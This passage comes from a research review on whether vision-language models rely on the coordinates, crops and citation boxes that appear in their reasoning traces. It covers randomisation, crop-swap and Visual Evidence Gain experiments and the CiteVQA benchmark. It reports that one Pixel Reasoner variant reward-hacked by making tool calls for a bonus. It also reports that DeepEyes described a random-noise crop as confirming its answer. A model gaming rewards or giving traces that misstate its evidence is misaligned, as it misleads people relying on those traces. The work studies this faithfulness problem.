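Yan and colleagues sampled 20 traces per question and measured how much average accuracy changed. MultihopSpatial and SpatialMQA test spatial reasoning, V* tests perception of small details, and CountQA tests counting. The last two rows are models that Yan and colleagues trained.

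| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V* | CountQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR, first stage only | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| TreeVGR, fully trained | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| iVGR-8B | −0.93 | −0.41 | −0.99 | −2.64 |
| DeepEyes | +0.63 | +0.02 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| Yan and colleagues, "appended" | −1.64 | −0.61 | −2.36 | −0.23 |
| Yan and colleagues, "reflection" | −3.63 | −2.50 | −4.16 | −3.88 |

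The existing models lost less than one percentage point on spatial reasoning and small details when every coordinate they wrote was false. TreeVGR and iVGR lost more on counting. TreeVGR's drop appeared only after reinforcement learning, which included about 7,000 counting questions and rewarded the model for drawing a box around every object.

These figures are changes in average accuracy, not the share of answers that changed. If random coordinates turned some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right, the change in accuracy would be zero. Counting the changed answers would better measure the coordinates' influence.

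TreeVGR's training may also have made it unusually resistant to this test. It was trained on thousands of traces in which a random wrong box appears and is then rejected in the text, so it might use its boxes when they look right and rely on the image when they do not. The randomisation results show that TreeVGR does not need correct coordinates to answer these questions, but they are weaker evidence that it ignores correct coordinates when it has them.

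### Training on false coordinates

Yan and colleagues suspected that existing models had learned from their training data to disregard their boxes. In TreeVGR's first-stage data, they found boxes that were far too large or around the wrong thing, and a model gains little from reading such boxes back. In one trace, the question is whether a book is about travel, and the title, the picture of a steam train and the subtitle all have the same box. Another trace uses one box for both a fence and the train to its right.

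Yan and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,368 traces. Gemini 3.5 Flash first explained each answer in plain text, then rewrote the explanation to include annotated points. Many of the annotations came from data that Zhang, Deng and colleagues had derived from masks. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on this set several times, each time replacing a larger share of the coordinates with random ones. They ran the randomisation test on each resulting model.

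Random coordinates at test time lowered the model's MultihopSpatial score by 3.63 points when it had been trained on accurate coordinates, but by only 0.15 points when it had been trained on fully random ones. In the second case, the model had learned to ignore coordinates that carried no information. As the training coordinates got worse, accuracy stayed roughly the same on MultihopSpatial, SpatialMQA and TreeBench, and fell steadily only on CountQA.

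On the three benchmarks where accuracy held, this repeats the 2020 result, in which training on the wrong regions worked as well as training on the right ones. It also shows, as the HINT experiments could not, that the models' reliance on their coordinates varied a great deal while their accuracy hardly changed. A developer who tracks only accuracy therefore can't tell whether a model still relies on the boxes in its traces.

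The phrasing around a coordinate also affected how much models relied on it. In the "appended" format, the coordinate follows the object's name, as in "a silver knife [81, 480] lying flat". In the "reflection" format, the model returns to the location with "Let's look at" or "Looking at", followed by the coordinate and a description of what is there. As the table shows, models trained on the reflection format relied more on their coordinates on all four benchmarks. Their accuracy was significantly higher only on counting, by 2.7 points on CountQA and 3.0 on FSC-147, a set of photographs with many similar objects. On V*, false coordinates hurt the reflection model's performance more than the appended model's, but their ordinary accuracy was almost the same (84.4% and 83.9%, respectively). Developers can apparently make a model depend more on what it displays, and so make the trace a better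 guide to the answer, without improving accuracy.

### Comparing boxes with equally good text

Most claims that boxes help rest on a comparison with an untrained model or with weak text reasoning. Yan and colleagues had each explanation with and without coordinates, so they trained matching models on the two versions. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks.

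After the first stage of training, coordinates improved accuracy by 3.6 points on CountQA and 2.6 on FSC-147. They made no significant difference on any of the nine benchmarks for spatial reasoning and fine detail. After reinforcement learning, the counting gains remained, at 3.4 and 2.1 points, but the models with coordinates had become significantly worse on three spatial benchmarks, by as much as 5.5 points. On V*, which has only 191 questions, the gain was 2.3 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so coordinates may still help with small details.

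Zhang, Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite for spatial reasoning. They also trained matched versions, starting from Gemma3-4B, and the versions with boxes or points scored higher on every benchmark. On EmbSpatial, a spatial benchmark, the model with boxes scored 59.9% and the text-only model 20.5%. But the original Gemma3-4B, before this training, scored 49.1%. The text-only model's performance had collapsed during reinforcement learning as its traces grew shorter and shorter. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that the tags around each object gave the traces a structure that kept training stable. If so, much of the advantage came from the format and is little evidence of whether the model used the locations.

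In their experiments, accurate locations seem to have helped models that write boxes. Adding a reward for accurate boxes raised these models' accuracy on all six benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The same kind of reward had no consistent effect on models that write points. For counting, Zhang, Deng and colleagues got better results with points, while Yan and colleagues got better results with boxes.

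### Objects that are hard to name

Yan and colleagues explain why counting is an exception using the idea of an undescribable reference, a thing in the image that is hard to single out in words. A model reasoning about a knife and a cake can keep track of them as "the knife" and "the cake". But if it has to count forty similar grey shapes, it has no good names for the ones it has already counted, so coordinates serve as their names.

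They tested this with three artificial tasks. In wire-tracing, eight tangled wires run between lettered terminals on the left and right, and the model has to find where a given wire ends. In counting, it has to find every copy of an outlined polygon among up to 41 grey ones. In arrow-following, each of 48 grey blobs has an arrow pointing to another blob, and the model has to follow the arrows for up to six steps.

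For each task, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer directly, reason in text, or reason with coordinates. In the arrow task, a text trace has to identify each blob by its rough position, such as sixth from the left in the middle-left part of the picture. The trace with coordinates gives [311, 632] instead. On wire-tracing, the model scored 69.3% with coordinates and 24.4% with text, where guessing would give 12.5%. On counting, it scored 95.2% with coordinates and 34.4% when answering directly.

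Yan and colleagues then added written labels to the pictures, so that a text trace could refer to an object as "blob 37". With these labels, text reasoning beat coordinates on all three tasks. The model still had to look carefully at the images, but it no longer needed coordinates to identify an object.

In these tasks, a coordinate marks the model's place in the image. Each step of the arrow-following trace starts from the location written in the previous step, so a wrong coordinate at step two should send the model to the wrong blob at step three. That would make the trace a fairly good account of how the model got its answer. The accuracy gap supports this reading but does not prove it, because Yan and colleagues report the randomisation test for the public benchmarks and not for these tasks, and they trained each version only once.

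Most public benchmarks use questions about objects that have names, which would explain why coordinates rarely help on them. Yan and colleagues made the BrickVision benchmark to test models on objects without names. Its 1,000 questions are about piles of toy bricks that differ in small details of shape. In three of the tasks, the model must point to the two identical piles, the one pile without a match, or a piece shown only in outline in an enlarged inset. The fourth task is to count the bricks of a certain size that meet a condition, such as having a small brick on top.

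Most current models do badly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%. GPT-6 Astra reached 68.7%, and Yan and colleagues leave open why it is so far ahead. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on similar scenes, with text reasoning or with coordinates:

| BrickVision task | Fine-tuned, text | Fine-tuned, coordinates | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a piece from an inset | 85.2% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
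| Count bricks | 66.4% | 95.3% | 25.2% |
| Find the identical pair | 39.1% | 64.7% | 74.8% |
| Find the pile without a twin | 54.1% | 79.9% | 84.8% |
| Overall | 61.2% | 82.9% | 68.7% |

Writing coordinates seems to help with the reasoning itself, since the largest gap is on the counting task, where the answer is a whole number. Three of the other tasks require a point as the answer, so a model that has practised writing coordinates might have an unfair advantage on them.

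### Do wrong boxes mislead the model?

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had a different explanation for why models often do better without boxes. They marked the correct regions for a benchmark of very high-resolution images and grouped the questions by how closely the model's boxes matched those regions, measured by IoU. DeepEyes did better with its crops than in plain text when the IoU was above 0.5, and worse when the crops were poor. The researchers concluded that bad crops mislead the model by adding irrelevant pixels. TreeVGR, which writes coordinates without cropping, did worse with boxes at every level of IoU. They attributed this to interference, meaning that having to write coordinates makes it harder for the model to answer the question.

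Two of iVGR's failures illustrate these explanations. In one, the model had to count the computers on a table, but it boxed only some of them and gave the wrong total. In the other, it boxed the right storage container but misread the hazard numbers on the label. It got both right when it reasoned in plain text.

The pattern for DeepEyes may have another cause. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions by how well one set of traces had located the object. A trace that happened to find the object would probably also describe it correctly, but the plain-text trace for the same question was not selected in this way. This alone could make crops look helpful when the IoU is high and harmful when it is low. For TreeVGR, the same bias favours the traces with accurate boxes, yet plain text still did better.

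Yan and colleagues argue that errors in the boxes cannot be the whole explanation, because making every coordinate wrong barely changed the scores on spatial and perception questions. For models that only write coordinates, this is a strong objection to the idea that wrong boxes mislead them, except in counting. It is not an objection to the idea of interference, because a model whose coordinates a program keeps replacing still has to write them, so any interference from writing is present in both conditions. Yan and colleagues also found losses on three spatial benchmarks after reinforcement learning, as we would expect if writing coordinates interferes with reasoning. A model trained to write equally long strings of irrelevant numbers would make a useful comparison, since writing them could interfere with its reasoning but could not give it a wrong location.

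Errors in the coordinates do seem to matter when the question is about the numbers themselves, as in charts, where the coordinates of the plotted points are the data. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models did better on charts when they started from the correct coordinates, while starting from coordinates they had extracted themselves helped little or made them worse. Correct boxes can also help with photographs. When Wang and colleagues added the annotated boxes to TreeBench questions as text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 37.0% to 43.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.1% to 61.0%. Those boxes showed the models where to look, but coordinates that a model writes itself come from what it has already found in the image, and they add little new information on most questions about nameable objects.

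## Crops returned to the model as it reasons

Unlike written coordinates, a crop gives the model a new image. A program outside the model makes the crop, so researchers can swap in a different image and check whether the answer changes. On one widely used benchmark, this swap barely changes one model's accuracy and cuts another's by two thirds, but both results are harder to interpret than they look.

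### The crop-and-zoom loop

The open models DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL work in roughly the same way. After each passage of reasoning, the model either answers or writes a tool call with the coordinates of a box. The system appends the enlarged crop to the context, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a limit on tool calls.

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL's tool call. The call specifies a box, with coordinates from 0 to 1000, and the number of the image to crop. Image 0 is the original and higher numbers are earlier crops, so the model can zoom in on a crop it already has. The original image stays in the context, so the model can still answer from it after receiving a useless crop.

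### Rewards for cropping

Models do not readily learn to zoom in. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, it was reluctant to crop and often chose poor regions. They therefore added a bonus to the reward:

reward = accuracy + format + tool bonus (only if the answer is correct and the model made at least one crop)

Like GRIT's reward, the bonus does not depend on where the region is.

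Zheng and colleagues used V* and HR-Bench, a benchmark of photographs in 4K and 8K resolution, to compare several versions of the training.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| Crops allowed, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for cropping, right or wrong | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
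| Bonus for cropping and answering correctly | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. Text-only training on the same data raised the V* score by 17.3 points, compared with 18.9 for DeepEyes. Zheng and colleagues still call crops essential for fine detail, because DeepEyes beat the text-only model by almost 12 points on the 8K images. But that gap could also have other causes, since the two models were trained separately. The text-only model and the one that had stopped cropping scored 22 points apart on the 4K images, although neither used crops.

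Taking the tool away from a single trained model is more informative. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports a replication of DeepEyes that scored 85.5% on V* with the tool and 83.3% without it. On HR-Bench at 4K, it scored 71.5% with the tool and 73.5% without it. At 8K, where the crops had seemed essential, it scored 69.9% with the tool and 68.9% without it.

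Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, explain why models give up on cropping. A model that is new to the tool makes mistakes with it and earns less than it would by reasoning in text, and many training questions don't require the tool anyway. They call this a learning trap. To avoid it, they first had the model imitate written examples, some of which crop the wrong place and then correct the mistake. During reinforcement learning they added a "curiosity" bonus and a penalty for excessive calls:

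- bonus for a trace that uses the tool = α × max(H − rate, 0)
- penalty = β × min(N − calls, 0)

Here "rate" is the share of the model's attempts at a question that use the tool, H is the target rate, N is the maximum number of calls, and α and β are weights. If H is 0.3 and the model zooms in during one attempt in ten, that attempt earns a bonus of 0.2α, even if its answer is wrong. The bonus disappears once the model zooms in during three attempts in ten.

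Without the bonus, the model's tool use fell from about 55% of its attempts to zero within 240 training steps. It still scored 81.1% on V*, compared with 84.3% for the full Pixel Reasoner. Another version, trained without the examples of corrected mistakes, kept calling the tool even as more and more of the calls failed. Its traces could end in the right answer even when they contained error messages from the tool. Su and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, because the model collected the bonus by making calls and got its answers from text reasoning.

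The other two models are trained with different incentives. Mini-o3's training uses over-turn masking, which leaves out attempts that run out of turns instead of counting them as failures. According to *InSight-o3* (2025), this encourages longer searches. Qwen3-VL's training rewards correct answers, good reasoning across turns, and keeping the number of tool calls close to a target set by a larger model for each question, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The tool-call reward depends on how many crops the model requests, not on what they show.

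### Swapping the crop and falsifying the text

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner used their crops. They changed either the pictures or the words in traces that contained at least one crop.

To change the pictures, they moved and resized the box at random until its IoU with the original was below 0.1, then replaced the real crop with the resulting one and left the text the same. To change the words, they had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning and left the crops the same. The mistake had to contradict the correct answer and support one of the wrong options. For example, if the question was about the colour of a cart, GPT-4o would change the colour everywhere the trace mentioned it. The model then answered from the altered trace.

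The textual effect is the change in accuracy after the words change, and the visual effect is the change after the crops change. Both are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | DeepEyes, textual | DeepEyes, visual | Pixel Reasoner, textual | Pixel Reasoner, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | −13.09 | −1.05 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

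All six textual effects were statistically significant, and none of the visual effects were. Replacing the crops with random noise gave similar results. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the text switched more answers between right and wrong than changing the crops did.

They conclude that the models largely ignore their crops and rely on text. The claim about crops is better supported than the claim about text, because the false text is a stronger intervention. It gives a wrong answer, whereas the misplaced crop only lacks evidence for the right one. A fairer comparison would use a crop edited to show a cart of the wrong colour. Even when the reasoning supported a wrong option, DeepEyes's accuracy fell by only 13 points, from 89%. Most of its answers stayed correct despite false text or false crops, probably because the original image was still available.

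This test shares a weakness that Yan and colleagues identified in editing finished traces. If the model wrote "the cart is green" after zooming in, that sentence stays in the trace when the crop is swapped. A small effect from the swap could therefore mean that the model had already written down what it needed from the crop.

### Accurate crops that make no difference

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the crops contained the evidence. GPT-4o judged crops relevant if they supported the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question correctly from the crops alone. On V*, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in about 90% of cases on both measures.

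On V*, DeepEyes' crops were relevant in 50.0% of traces and sufficient in 59.4%, while Pixel Reasoner's were relevant in 26.2% and sufficient in 41.0%. But the models answered 89.0% and 87.4% of the questions correctly, so many of their correct answers cannot have come from the crops alone.

How often DeepEyes' crops were sufficient depended heavily on the type of question. On questions about an attribute of one object, such as its colour, the crops were sufficient 85.4% of the time. On questions about how two objects are positioned, they were sufficient only 19.4% of the time, but the model still answered 86.8% of these questions correctly. DeepEyes' crops on V* covered less than 1% of the image on average, which is often enough to show one small object but seldom two. An insufficient crop can still help if the model combines it with the full image.

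The attribute questions show most clearly that a crop can be accurate without being faithful to the model's reasoning. DeepEyes usually cropped the right object, so a reader checking the trace would find the evidence there. But swapping those crops for misplaced ones lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point.

### A causal graph for crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, designed tests that avoid the problem of leftover text. They start with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The image and question can influence the answer by three routes:

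- **Directly.** The model answers from its first view of the image.
- **Through the crop.** The model makes a tool call, the call determines which crop comes back, and the content of the crop influences the answer.
- **Through the call alone.** Writing the call changes the answer regardless of what comes back, for example by making the model more confident in its first guess.

Only the second route makes the crop part of how the model reached its answer. One of the researchers' examples shows how the other routes can produce a trace that looks just as good. The question is what a glove is made of, and the options are rubber, cotton, kevlar and leather. DeepEyes writes that rubber is common for gloves used in food preparation and proposes zooming in "to confirm its material". The researchers return a rectangle of random coloured pixels instead of the crop. DeepEyes then writes that the glove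 is "indeed" made of a flexible material that matches rubber, describes its smooth texture, and answers "rubber".

To test these routes, the researchers removed the tool, replaced every crop during a run, or replaced one crop at a single step.

### Removing the tool and returning random crops

For the first intervention, Wang and colleagues gave each model a prompt that did not mention the tool and compared its accuracy with and without the tool. For the second, they let the model choose a crop as usual but returned one of the same size from a random place in the image. They did this while the model was still reasoning, so everything it wrote afterwards followed the random crop. The last column gives the share of rollouts (complete attempts at a question) that reached the limit of 12 calls when the crops were random.

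| Model, on V* | Without the tool | With the tool | With random crops | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

DeepEyes' accuracy was the same with real crops and with no tool, and half a point higher with random crops. This result confirms what Liu and colleagues found, and leftover text cannot explain it. Absolute scores differ between studies, from 83.3% here to 90.1% in the original DeepEyes paper, so comparisons are safest within one study.

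Thyme crops images by writing short programs. Its accuracy also hardly changed with random crops, but it made only 0.1 calls per question on average, so random crops could not have had much effect. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether Thyme uses the crops it gets.

How much the tool helps also depends on the questions. On VisualProbe, a harder set of visual search questions, Mini-o3 scored 55.0% with the tool and 33.7% without. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader benchmark, the tool lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.7% to 51.0%.

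### Why random crops hurt Qwen3-VL and Mini-o3 so much

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 84.2% of the questions correctly without any crops, so losing their content should lower its accuracy by only about seven points from 91.1%. Its drop of about sixty points, to 30.4%, therefore doesn't prove that its answers come from its crops.

Much of the rest comes from repeated calls. Qwen3-VL often detects that a random crop does not match its request and makes another call, which returns another random crop. The average number of calls per question rose from 1.1 to 6.5 for Qwen3-VL and from 2.1 to 9.1 for Mini-o3. Rollouts that reached the limit without giving an answer counted as wrong.

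Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and required an answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with random crops rose to 73.0%, Qwen3-VL-4B's to 69.6% and Mini-o3's to 36.6%. Combining these results with the accuracy without the tool divides each drop into three parts, in percentage points:

| Model | Total drop | Recovered by requiring an answer | Loss of the tool's benefit | Remaining drop |
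|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2 | 31.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 45.7 |

Wang and colleagues say the drop in accuracy that remains when the models must answer is consistent with a loss of useful evidence, but that other reactions may contribute. The comparison with tool-free accuracy suggests that those other reactions account for most of the drop. With random crops and a required answer, all three models did worse than with no crops at all, so the random crops must have done some harm themselves, perhaps by misleading the models or filling the context with irrelevant pictures. Mini-o3 did especially badly, with less than half the accuracy it achieved from the image alone.

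The score also depends on the type of false crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 28.8% with noise, but 61.8% with blank black rectangles. None of these should help it answer, so the difference must come from how the model reacts to them. In the glove example, it treated the blank rectangle as a technical problem and went back to the original image.

These drops still show that the models process their crops, because a model that ignored them would not be prompted to try again. But a large drop in accuracy is poor evidence that the crop produced the answer in an ordinary rollout, since the drop may mostly measure how the model handles a broken tool.

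### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention changes one crop and measures its immediate effect, before the model can make more calls. Wang and colleagues stop the trace, add the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability of each option. They then compute the probability gap:

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. They measure it before the tool call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

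VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

Suppose that before zooming in on the glove, a model gives rubber a probability of 0.50 and leather 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. With the real crop, the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.10, and the gap is 0.75. With a random crop, they become 0.60 and 0.25, and the gap is 0.35. The real crop raises the gap by 0.55 and the random crop raises it by 0.15. VEG is the difference, 0.40, which is the part of the increase that depends on what the crop shows. Both versions contain the same earlier text and the same zoom call, so any effect of the call alone cancels out.

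Wang and colleagues averaged over three random crops for each call. They counted a model as saturated when the gap before the call was above 0.95.

| Model, on V* | Rise with real crop | Rise with random crop | Mean VEG | Calls with VEG near zero | Saturated calls | Mean VEG, other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% | 0.08 |
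| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% | 0.55 |

DeepEyes becomes much more confident in the correct answer after cropping, but a random crop produces 87% of that rise. Some of the rise may come from how it is measured. To measure confidence before the call, the researchers force DeepEyes to answer when it was about to use the tool, and its probabilities may be unusually uncertain at that point. That uncertainty would not affect VEG, which compares only the two versions after the call.

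Qwen3-VL-8B behaves very differently. Random crops have almost no average effect on it, while real crops have a large effect when it is not already confident. When it was unsure, its crops usually influenced the answer. More than half of its calls had near-zero VEG, but most of those came when it was already almost certain, so that share alone does not show that the model generally fails to use its crops.

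That influence was not always helpful. In rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean VEG was −0.20, so the real crops moved it away from the correct option compared with random ones. A crop can therefore contribute to a model's answer by misleading it.

### Four groups of rollouts

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort rollouts into four groups. A rollout with no tool call is "no call". A rollout with tool calls is "calling without looking" if the model was saturated before its first call or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. Among the rest, a rollout is "looking without planning" if the model kept calling after it became saturated or if it reached the call limit. All others are "calibrated".

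| Group, on V* | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 19.4% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Calling without looking | 72.8% | 58.6% | 70.7% | 34.6% |
| Looking without planning | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Calibrated | 7.9% | 24.1% | 20.9% | 45.0% |

The written reasoning gives some independent support for these labels. The model had already stated its final answer before its first call in about 58% of the rollouts labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of calibrated rollouts. Mini-o3's traces also show failures in planning. It often made tiny adjustments around the same spot instead of searching elsewhere. In one set of 1,528 rollouts, 20 reached the call limit, and none of those 20 ended with a correct answer.

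Most of the tool's benefit came from calibrated rollouts, which made up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts. The tool raised accuracy in this group by 36.2 points, which added 7.6 points to overall accuracy. The total gain was slightly smaller, at 6.9 points, because the other groups lost a little. Wang and colleagues call the overall gain an illusion in the sense that it makes crops look generally useful when they help in only a minority of rollouts.

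The definition of the groups partly guarantees this result. VEG measures movement toward the correct answer, so a rollout can count as calibrated only if at least one crop made the correct answer more likely. Such rollouts would naturally show the largest gains in accuracy.

The labels can also be misleading. If a model makes one call and the crop moves it strongly toward a wrong answer, VEG is negative and therefore below 0.01. The rollout then counts as "calling without looking" even though the crop may have determined the answer. The group also includes every rollout in which the model was saturated from the start, whether or not the crop had any effect. The 72.8% for DeepEyes is therefore the share of rollouts in which the crops had little room to help or did not help, not a direct measure of how often the model ignored them.

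The exact shares also depend on the thresholds. Mini-o3's calibrated share is 33.0% if saturation begins at 0.80 and 52.4% if it begins at 0.99. The ranking of the models is more stable. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 show similar patterns on HR-Bench 4K.

### When a swap changes nothing

Saturation cannot explain most of DeepEyes' result. On V*, the model was not saturated at 98 of its 154 first calls, and VEG was still close to zero for 73.5% of those 98. This is stronger evidence than the unchanged accuracy, because the crops could have made a difference at these calls and mostly did not.

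However, Wang and colleagues define saturation only for the correct answer. If a model is almost certain of a wrong option, its gap is near −1 and its call counts as unsaturated. A good crop could in principle improve that gap a lot, but the model's answer may be no easier to change than if the model were certain of the right one.

A more general problem is that all of these tests replace the crop but leave the original image in the context, so the model could still read the same region from the original. The tests therefore measure what the crop adds to the original image, not whether the model used the pixels in that region.

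This matters particularly for DeepEyes, whose official evaluation settings allow up to 16,384 image tokens for the original image, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. The first view can therefore already contain a lot of detail. An experimenter could cover the glove in the original, return a clear crop of the glove, and see whether the model can still answer. A second test could leave the original intact but return a crop that shows a leather glove in the same place. If the answer changed to "leather", the model would have to be using the crop.

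Until someone runs such tests, the most defensible conclusion is that DeepEyes' crops usually mark the right object on simple questions but rarely help produce the answer, though they may still show where the evidence was.

### Does training improve the use of crops or the model itself?

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether crops explain why models improve after training with them. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with crop-and-zoom, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some, and tested both with and without the tool throughout training. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

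The change in accuracy with the tool equals the change in accuracy without it plus the change in the gap between accuracy with and without the tool. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole training run, averaged across six benchmarks. The change in the gap, which reflects the tool, made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, so most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tool.

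When tested without the tool, models trained without it did about as well as models trained with it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively.

These percentages measure what changed during training, not how much a trained model relies on its crops. At the start of training, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it. Its accuracy then rose faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank. Qwen2.5-VL initially did worse with the tool, scoring 42.2% compared with 48.4% without it.

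Ma and colleagues counted how many answers the tool corrected and how many it spoiled. Training mainly reduced the number it spoiled. For Qwen2.5-VL, much of the early harm came from the tool's description in the prompt, even when the model did not call the tool. The models became only slightly better, if at all, at using crops to solve questions they still could not answer on their own.

The researchers examined some of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL never learned to answer, with or without the cropping tool. In 82 of 100 cases where the model had not cropped the image, they judged that it should have. Of the 99 cases where it had cropped, the crop was in the wrong place in 52. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence but the model still gave the wrong answer, and in the remaining 10 the target was still hard to make out after zooming.

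Rewarding the use of crops did not solve this. When Ma and colleagues added a small bonus for correct answers that used the tool, Qwen2.5-VL cropped more often. It corrected more of its wrong answers but also changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. The bonus had little effect on Qwen3-VL.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of the crops. They collected 269 cases in which a trained model answered wrongly without the tool and correctly after cropping. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the crop had helped in a way that made sense to a person, for example by showing the object in question. All three agreed that it had in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The judges could assess only how plausible each trace looked, but these are also the cases in which the crop is most likely to have mattered. Together with Qwen3-VL's high VEG when it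 was uncertain, these results suggest that its crops can be a good guide to how it answers questions it cannot solve from the first view.

Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome-only rewards cause the many crops that contribute nothing. If two rollouts both crop the glove and answer "rubber", they get the same reward even if only one used the crop. The rewards for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner also encourage calls that the answer doesn't need. But none of these studies trained otherwise identical models with rewards for used and unused crops, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues did find that rewarding sufficient, tightly drawn crops, a method they call SCCM, strengthened the visual effect on V* to −3.66 points.

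### Closed models

All of these results come from open models with at most eight billion parameters. The tests that remove the tool or return false crops require only control over the tool, so outside researchers could run them on a closed model if its developer let them supply the crops. VEG also requires the probability of each answer option at intermediate points in the trace.

Wang and colleagues could not test o3 or o4-mini, because OpenAI did not provide access to those probabilities or a way to change the intermediate images. The 95.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 on V* therefore does not show whether its crops influenced its answers. The results for open models do not show this either, because DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B respond very differently to crops from the same kind of tool.

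## Evidence boxes cited in long documents

In document question answering, boxes usually serve as citations for an answer, unlike the crops and written coordinates that a model produces while working toward one. The model receives a long PDF as page images, answers a question about it, and gives the page number and coordinates of each region that supports the answer.

Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA, released in May 2026, to test this. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages. Each citation must cover a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. In the example given to the models, the answer states that a company's copper tube capacity grew from 798,000 to 1.31 million tons, cites the paragraph, and then subtracts one figure from the other. The box comes after the statement it supports, so it can't have influenced that statement.

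### How CiteVQA scores a citation

Ma and colleagues first used a program called MinerU to divide every page into elements such as paragraphs and tables. AI agents then collected elements that belong together, and a model wrote a question and answer based on them. The researchers discarded any question that a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer without the document. They then masked elements and labelled an element crucial if a strong model could not answer the question without it. They also dropped questions with no single crucial element, which excluded cases where either of two passages could supply the answer.

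A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 5, and separately scores how well the cited regions support it. Recall is the share of crucial elements that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) counts a question as correct if

answer ≥ 4 and (support ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6).

For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how much a material's energy gap widens, and correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 to get 0.26 electronvolts. Its boxes matched only half of the crucial elements, too few to meet the recall condition, but the judge gave them a 4 for support, so the question counted as correct.

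| Model | Answer score | SAA | Correct pages cited | Crucial elements matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9% | 7.7% |

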